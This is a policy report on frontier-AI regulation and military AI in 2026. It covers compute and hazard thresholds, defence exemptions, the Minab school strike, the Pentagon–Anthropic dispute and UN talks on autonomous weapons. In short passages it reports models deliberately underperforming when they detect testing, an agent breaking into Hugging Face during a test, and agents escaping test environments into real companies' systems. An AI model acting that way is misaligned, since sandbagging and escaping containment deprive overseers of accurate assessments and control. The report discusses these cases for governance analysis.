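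*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a congressional proposal from November 2026, would replace this with a public scale of hazard levels. Its text is unsigned and names no sponsor or chamber of Congress. Standards officials, national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish the levels and the safeguards required at each. Independent federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and check that each model's safeguards matched its level.

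The proposal is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Energy Department categorizes facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far an accident could spread. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, to 4, for agents such as Ebola, which people handle in sealed suits or sealed cabinets. With a similar scale for AI, officials would only have to agree on which abilities call for which precautions, without having to predict a death toll.

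The comparison is weaker for measurement. An inspector can weigh plutonium, but a model's ability depends on the tools and prompts it gets, and some models have deliberately done worse when they noticed they were being tested. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects to capability tests partly because the methods and metrics for loss of control do not yet exist. Tests do exist for parts of it. Britain's institute, for example, has tested whether models can copy themselves, but nobody has shown how to combine such results into a level from 1 to 4.

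### Three cases

To illustrate the differences, suppose three models each took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. One large company trains the first, which gives expert help with pathogens but is poor at hacking. Another large company trains the second, which is excellent at hacking but weak in biology. A government gradually gives the third the work of its clerks, analysts and police, until no group of people can stop the government by refusing to cooperate.

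| | Pathogen expert | Skilled hacker | Slow concentration of power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Arguable |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Covered | Only if it attacks without meaningful human oversight | Not covered |
| Biden's order | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| June 2026 order | Not covered | Covered, but voluntary | Not covered |
| Proposed hazard scale | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

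The pathogen model fits nearly every definition. The exception is the June 2026 order, whose benchmark measures only hacking, so skill at advising on biological weapons would not qualify a model. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026, that would make review by the National Security Agency compulsory and extend it to chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

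Smaller models are harder to cover. If the company had trained its pathogen expert with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the EU's law would cover it, but neither state law would. A specialised model trained on genetic sequences with 5 × 10²³ operations would fall outside the state laws and also the EU rules for general-purpose models, which require "significant generality" (*Article 51*). Only Biden's order had a threshold low enough to cover such a model, and Trump revoked it.

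The state laws cover a model that gives a person expert-level help with CBRN weapons, but they cover cyberattacks only if the model itself acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang used the hacking model as a tutor and approved each step of an attack that cost hospitals $2 billion, the damage would pass the threshold, but the attack would not be one of the listed causes. If the gang gave the model a target and left it to attack unsupervised, the law would probably apply. No court has ruled on how much supervision is "meaningful". The distinction matters less in the EU, because the code treats cyber offence as a risk whether or not a person is directing it.

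Almost none of these tests cover a slow concentration of power, because it involves no single incident and may cause no deaths or property damage. California and New York also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and a government gaining this kind of power could ensure that its actions were lawful. Under the proposed hazard scale, examiners would focus strictly on national security.

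The European definition might apply, since it includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole and does not require a single event. If the government used the model to manipulate voters, the code's fourth risk would apply as well. But if it used the model to replace clerks, the relevant rules would be other parts of the AI Act, which regulate AI that decides on welfare benefits or helps the police. Those rules mainly protect the person whose case is being decided, and no official is responsible for noticing that the state no longer needs its employees' consent. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover the replacement of soldiers.

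### Are thresholds worth having?

A developer knows before training begins whether a computing threshold will apply, so it can hire people and plan tests in advance. A regulator can check the amount of computing used against records of chips and electricity without understanding the model. The threshold places little burden on universities and small firms, since few of them come near 10²⁶ operations. Because New York copied California's numbers, companies also don't have to keep two sets of definitions.

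A law based wholly on capabilities would have a practical problem, because someone would have to test every model to find out which ones need testing. Computing power works well as a simple first filter for choosing which models to test, but it is a poor measure of danger and becomes less reliable over time.

Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year (an illustrative figure). The pathogen model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 7 × 10²⁵ next year, and neither state law would cover it, even though it would have the same knowledge. Two years after that, it would take about 7 × 10²⁴ and fall below the threshold for the European presumption as well. Cheaper chips cause the opposite error, because more and more ordinary models will cross a fixed threshold.

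Tests based on a system's cost, revenue or release can have similar gaps. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown of AI systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Two members of Congress introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. But the bill covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The agent ran on an unreleased model and began its attack during a test, so the bill would probably not have covered the breach that prompted it.

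California uses its 50-person threshold to decide what companies must write about. Anthropic has privately proposed a federal bill that would use it to decide when the government can stop a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to block a model if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above California's two thresholds, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. This would be a test that a model could fail. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill. Under that bill, licensed outside verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough, as Rep. Trahan's office (2026) explains.

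A threshold that is adequate for a report may be too high for a court order. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Officials would have to convince a judge that an unprecedented harm was both foreseeable and imminent. That might be possible if a model were already attacking a power grid, but it would be much harder if a model had taught someone to grow a virus, because the outbreak might still be a year away.

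The Californian and European rules on incidents also have no way to combine related events that each fall below the threshold, according to a comparison cited by Schwab and colleagues. The comparison also found no duty to report near misses and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. If copies of one model committed thirty thefts of $40 million each, the losses would total $1.2 billion, more than the legal threshold for a catastrophe. A developer could still treat them as thirty separate incidents, none of them catastrophic. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to learn from, and the same reasoning seems to apply to AI.

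Some of the laws provide for updates. The Commission can change the EU's computing threshold without a new act of parliament. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations on updating the definitions, the first by 1 January 2027. The department is to reconsider which models and developers the law covers. The thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars, and the single-incident requirement, would stay the same unless legislators chose to change them.

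## Why do most AI laws leave out the military, and what governs it instead?

None of the thresholds in the European, Californian or New York laws would stop an army from using its own dangerous AI system. Legislators have mostly left armed forces to regulate themselves through directives and memoranda, which a president or defence secretary can rewrite without a vote. American officials used to write mainly about the danger of unreliable weapons, but since January 2026 they have written more about the danger of adopting AI too slowly. Some of the older safeguards remain in force.

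### What the laws exclude

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act leaves national governments' powers over national security unchanged. It also exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it applies to private contractors as well as defence ministries.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." A country also need not apply the convention when protecting its national security interests, but it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions.

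The United States' civilian rules for how federal agencies use AI do not cover "national security systems". The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarises the legal definition of these as federal information systems that involve intelligence, code-breaking and encryption for national security, the command of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. Routine business software such as payroll is excluded, even at the Pentagon. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, Trump ordered a separate AI policy for these systems within 90 days and told officials to match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". He also ordered a classified annex, so only part of the result will be public.

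### The reasons, and how well they hold up

The EU's legal reason for exempting defence is that its founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. This is a real constraint, but it does not fully explain the exemption, because the EU already attaches conditions to military AI that it funds. Its defence research fund cannot support lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people. The Council of Europe had less choice, because its 1949 statute excludes national defence in almost the same words as its AI convention.

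European legislators also argued that international law is a better framework for lethal force. The law of war requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions before attacking. Many states also check that a new weapon is lawful before adopting it. But this law is mostly used to judge individual attacks, often years later. It sets no acceptable error rate for targeting software and does not require an outside body to test it.

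Secrecy is the most practical reason, since publishing test results would show enemies how to fool an army's weapons. The Pentagon would not discuss any particular system when asked about its reviews of autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). But secrecy is less of an obstacle to inspection than to publication. In 2026, Congress's auditors examined ten military AI projects and published their findings without revealing how the weapons work.

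Dual-use systems are the hardest to fit into these exemptions. Under the EU AI Act, a system sold to both an army and a police force has to comply. An army's use of a civilian system is exempt, but the Act begins to apply to a military system when police borrow it. If an army lent border police a drone that recognises faces, for instance, the developer would need records about training data and testing that it had no legal reason to keep when it built the drone. Somebody would also have to notice that the use had changed.

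### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It permits weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

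Most such weapons must go through these steps:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design. They ask whether it allows for human judgement, whether the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends, and how engineers will limit unintended attacks. Lawyers carry out a first review.
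2. Engineers test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to interfere.
3. Before the weapon enters service, senior officials look at the test results, the training of operators and the safeguards. Lawyers review it again.

Weapons that attack only targets an operator has chosen are exempt from the senior reviews, as are some supervised defences, such as guns that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* covers notification of these waivers.

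The Pentagon told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive is less strict than that, because it includes a review procedure for weapons that can choose targets on their own. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

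Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive, but there was no public sign of a new version by early December. Senator Gallego (2026) had objected to the deadline, asking how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and whether it had studied the risks properly. He warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after an accident, and that this gave adversaries a motive to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

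### Delay as the danger

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for an "AI-first" fighting force and ranked moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reprints its account. The new doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply those guidelines. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

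Trump's June memorandum replaced one that Biden issued in October 2024. Biden's officials also worried about losing ground to rivals, but they paired their memorandum with a list of banned uses and safeguards for other risky ones. For example, they barred the military from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless engineers had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw it. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and rescinded both the memorandum and its associated guidance.

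In their place, he required AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", where controllable means that people can monitor and correct the system. He gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods of testing it. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, took the memorandum and the order on hacking from three days earlier as signs of a more cautious approach. EPIC, a privacy group, took the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum's text partly supports both readings, but EPIC's seems more accurate on targeting, because a ban on a named use gives a commander clearer instructions than a general requirement that systems be robust. The follow-up guidance could restore some of the bans.

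In late September Hegseth signed a memorandum on defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of waiting as well as the risk of using a defence. Lawyers should finish reviewing these weapons within 10 days of getting the information they need, and officials will give interim approval when tests point to low or manageable risk. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, which probably makes approval the easier choice. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the memorandum does not authorise compromises to safety.

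Two days after signing it, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to build and supply drones and robots across the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command does not exist yet. The Pentagon is aiming for October 2027 and may need Congress to grant the budget and buying powers it wants, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). A small planning office already advises on testing priorities and on where the services should spend on autonomy. Its leaders set further near-term deadlines in an internal memo, Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

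America's allies also want to adopt AI quickly, but their main documents put more weight on conduct. In 2021 NATO adopted six principles, which each member applies itself: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability (people can detect a fault and switch the system off) and bias reduction. Britain's 2022 policy requires context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify and attack targets. Its 2024 rules make named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the defence ministry.

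| Document | Main danger in view | Main safeguard | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Unlawful or uncontrollable systems | Six principles, applied by members | In force |
| British policy and rules, 2022 and 2024 | Unsafe or poorly understood systems | Human involvement; named officers | In force |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Unintended attacks | Senior reviews and realistic tests | In force; no public update |
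| Biden's memorandum, 2024 | Harmful uses, and losing ground to rivals | Banned uses; extra checks on risky ones | Rescinded |
| Hegseth's AI strategy, January 2026 | Adopting AI too slowly | Left largely to other rules | In force |
| Trump's memorandum, June 2026 | Slow adoption, and suppliers who can switch systems off | Testing and controllability | In force |
| Counter-drone memorandum, September 2026 | Slow approval | Interim approvals; shared test results | In force |

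The Pentagon did not always follow its written principles for AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 "responsible AI" guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. However, the office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts, and the Pentagon told the auditors it was unlikely to fill the rest.

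### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Bloomberg reported that 123 children died. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths in total, citing UN and Iranian officials.

American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. According to Military Times, Anthropic's Claude was built into Maven, where it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

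The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and most of what is known comes from officials who described it anonymously to Bloomberg. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images had shown changes for nearly a decade, and an analyst noted some of them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database (The New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, 2026). Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence.

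The parties disagree about what to blame:

- Palantir said that supplying the data and spotting flaws in the intelligence were not its job, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. It later added tools to Maven that look for inconsistencies in old intelligence.
- Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI helped staff process information but that humans kept the final authority over what to attack.
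- Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame, not AI, because people had supplied Maven with stale data.
- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported.
- A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House replied that only Iran had committed war crimes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.
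- Iranian diplomats demanded that the commanders be held accountable, as Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports.

None of the published reporting shows that an AI system decided to attack a school. The wrong label was years old, and a planner working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake. But Maven had reduced the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and officials said the order for an overwhelming first assault left little time for checks. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for civilians near targets, and none of their members reviewed the site. AI therefore seems to have contributed by leaving less time for somebody to notice a playground, and by giving staff a reason to think the software had already checked.

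The senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 would probably not have prevented this, because they apply to weapons that select targets themselves. At Minab, people approved the target and the missiles flew to the coordinates. CSIS's proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon system would close that gap.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Because so little law covers military AI, a supplier's contract can be one of the few outside limits on how an army uses it. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

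Talks broke down, and on 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut ties with it. Claude was still part of Maven when the war on Iran began the next day.

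Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, 2026). Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might keep secret access to its models after delivery, but Lin found that it had none. She also pointed out that Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology only days before calling the company a danger (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*).

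On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the second case, which concerned a parallel designation under a different rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse work the contract allowed. They said they did not disagree with Lin's conclusions.

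The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, while other federal agencies can still use it. Anthropic said it was considering further review. Trump had meanwhile written much of the Pentagon's position into his June memorandum, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

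Each side has a reasonable worry. A commander cannot depend on software that might refuse an order in battle, and voters never chose Anthropic to set limits on the armed forces. But "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit where legislators have passed few laws. Congress could settle the matter by deciding whether to ban the two uses.

### Does security language loosen safety standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that it does in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Their paper begins with how societies decide that a machine is safe enough. They say that elected representatives and regulators decided how much risk was acceptable from American nuclear power in the middle of the Cold War. The engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a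 year per million people.

No government has set a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap themselves, using an arms race with China and speculation about extinction to make fast adoption seem worth almost any risk. They also accuse these groups of using engineering terms without their technical substance. A "safety case" traditionally sets out the evidence that one system is acceptably safe for one use. AI developers apply the term to general, unquantified claims, such as the claim that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Defence officials may then approve a system for targeting because it did well on tests that have little to do with targeting.

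The two approaches can differ widely. Engineers grade safety equipment by how often it fails when needed, and even the lowest of the four standard grades allows at most one failure in ten. Military Times cites Defense Department data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. Nobody would certify a reactor's shutdown system with that record, though the comparison is rough because people are supposed to check Maven's suggestions and the system may have improved.

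Regulators set public limits for civilian nuclear reactors, but the weapons programme exposed soldiers and people living near test sites to fallout. This weakens Khlaaf and Myers West's claim that the nuclear age offers a model for military AI. But it supports their main point, since officials accepted more risk where they could appeal to national security.

The best reply is that delay can also kill people. Suppose a gun that shoots down drones fails one time in ten. A standard of one failure in ten thousand would keep it in storage, even though soldiers under attack would be safer with it than with nothing. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as the yardstick because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason to test AI separately, but a commander still has to compare it with whatever else is available. The reply works well for Hegseth's counter-drone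 memorandum but badly for Minab, where the target was a building that had stood there for years and nobody had a reason to decide in minutes.

At least one of the risks they call speculative has already occurred. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and into real companies' systems. A traditional safety case for a logistics assistant, for example, might not have covered the possibility that the software would try to leave its test environment, so general tests of a model's abilities are a useful addition to tests of each use.

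The counter-drone memorandum is the clearest case so far in which officials cited a threat and then shortened safety and legal reviews. It is harder to tell whether they also accepted more dangerous systems, because the Pentagon does not publish an acceptable error rate for targeting software that outsiders could compare over time.

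## What have states agreed about autonomous weapons and nuclear decisions?

By early December 2026, no treaty specifically limited autonomous weapons or the use of AI in nuclear command. The law of war still applied. Governments had also held a series of UN votes and agreed to some voluntary principles, and the American and Chinese presidents had reached a spoken understanding. Agreement is difficult partly because delegations come to the talks with different concerns.

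### Three descriptions of the danger

In the humanitarian framing, the danger is a machine that chooses whom to kill. It may choose wrongly, and nobody may be clearly to blame. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects people cannot adequately foresee or control, and to restrict the rest, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Under this proposal, a drone that searches a town for anyone carrying a rifle would be illegal, while a ship's gun that shoots down missiles could stay in service with limits.

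The responsible-use framing, which the United States promoted under Biden, accepts autonomous weapons in principle. Under this framing, the main danger is that an army fields a system without testing it properly or training the people who use it, and the remedy is voluntary good practice. A thoroughly tested autonomous drone that targets people could satisfy every responsible-use principle and still violate the ban that the ICRC wants.

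The third framing concerns strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first, even during a crisis. The danger is that software could start a nuclear war by mistake, either by launching a weapon or by giving leaders a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. The usual rule is that people must make nuclear decisions. India, a nuclear power, endorsed this rule at the UN in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Nuclear powers can accept it fairly easily, since few leaders want to give up the decision.

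### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly can recommend rules but cannot impose them. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on a text in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes on it in December.

| Resolution | For–against–abstained | What it asked for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152–4–11 | A UN report on states' views |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Consultations in New York |
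| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Work on an agreement's elements, "with a view to future negotiation" |
| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 (committee vote) | 163–5–9 | Negotiations |
| Military AI, December 2024 | 159–2–5 | A UN report on states' views |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Informal exchanges in Geneva |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Human control and oversight of command systems |

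Support for the autonomous weapons resolutions has held up as they have gone from requesting a report to requesting negotiations. The states opposing them have changed more than the level of support. In the 2023 committee vote, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against and China abstained, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. By October 2026, it was one of five opponents, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, and China abstained again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

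The United States also reversed its position on the wider resolution on military AI. Only Russia and North Korea opposed it in 2024. A year later the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The only request in that text was that states meet and exchange views. The American position changed with the president, much as the White House's language on civilian AI had.

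Mexico and other countries proposed the nuclear resolution because they feared that a technical fault in AI could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons (TRANSCEND Media Service, *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*, 2025). Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The British, French and American votes seem odd at first, because all three countries had promised in 2022 to keep human control over nuclear decisions.

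The resolution's wording may explain some of this. It covers whole systems for command, control and communications, not just the order to fire, and it applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Governments that intend to keep their arsenals dislike that phrase. They may also not want the Assembly to tell them how to run their command systems, even where they already do what it asks. Their votes are therefore weak evidence that they plan to let AI launch nuclear weapons.

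### Geneva and the missed deadline

States hold detailed talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which they add protocols on particular weapons. The parties can ban a weapon before armies deploy it widely, as they did in 1995 with lasers designed to blind people. But the 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

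In November 2023 the parties agreed to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Human Rights Watch, 2024). In diplomacy, an "instrument" is any agreed text, binding or not. That year UN Secretary-General Guterres and the ICRC's president called for a binding treaty by 2026, so the review conference of November 2026 became the effective deadline. In September 2026 the parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

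The main proposals before the conference were far apart:

- Fifty states, in a group led by Ireland, wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days during 2027 and produce a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.
- The United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text. It largely prefers each state to set its own controls in line with the law of war.
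- Russia opposed new limits because, in its view, existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, as the news site The Insider reports.

China took a less definite position. It says it favours a binding agreement once conditions are ripe, which Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, described to Excélsior as calculated ambiguity.

Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and delegates argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on 21 November, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Some refused to let the mandate include the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The experts who write it will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress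 on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the new mandate a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Both views are defensible. The new mandate covers the instrument itself, while the 2023 mandate covered only its elements, and a binding protocol remains possible. But the United States and Russia can each block one in 2028 as easily as they did in 2026.

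In October, 163 states had voted for negotiations, but only about 100 backed binding rules in Geneva. Not every UN member belongs to the CCW, which explains part of the gap. The October vote also left room for a non-binding text. According to The Insider, which cites the Guardian, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey wanted an agreement with political but not legal force. France and Germany had also joined the October appeal for a strict negotiating mandate, which is hard to reconcile with that position, though they may have cared more about setting a timetable than about getting a treaty.

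Some observers want the states that support a treaty to negotiate one on their own, outside the CCW. States did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, and most of the world joined the landmine ban. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Five of Russia's neighbours, including Finland and Poland, have since left the landmine treaty because they fear an invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have similar limits. It could discourage manufacturers from making the weapons and give critics a standard to cite, but it would not bind the armies with the most advanced systems, and members that felt threatened could leave.

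### Voluntary principles lose their sponsor

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it promise to test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

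The first version also included a sentence calling on states to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. "Informing" would have covered early-warning software like the software that nearly misled Petrov's superiors. The United States dropped the sentence from the November version, so the states that endorsed the declaration made no promise about nuclear weapons.

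The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 50 countries endorsed the text of the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed that of the second, in Seoul in 2024, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. The United States endorsed both texts, while China endorsed only the first. The Seoul text restored the sentence on nuclear decisions that the United States had dropped.

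At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish foreign ministry's page for REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsers, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel.

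The text's 20 principles are mild, covering human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. Signatories share information about their national oversight only "where consistent with national security". In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) reports that, according to delegates, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. If so, the fall in signatures may be due more to that tension than to any objection to principles such as weapons testing. RSIS's commentary expresses doubt that there will be a fourth summit.

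The UN Institute for Disarmament Research planned to open a forum on military AI on 22 October 2026, which could take over some of this work. The institute's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. The forum is part of a centre that has received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The institute is also writing voluntary guidelines for companies, whose design choices affect how reliable a weapon is.

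### What Washington and Beijing have said to each other

| | Lima, November 2024 | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Risks and benefits of AI | Military decisions |
| Commitment | Human control | Talks, and a channel for urgent incidents | Humans "involved" |
| Record | Written accounts from both governments | White House fact sheet | A television interview |

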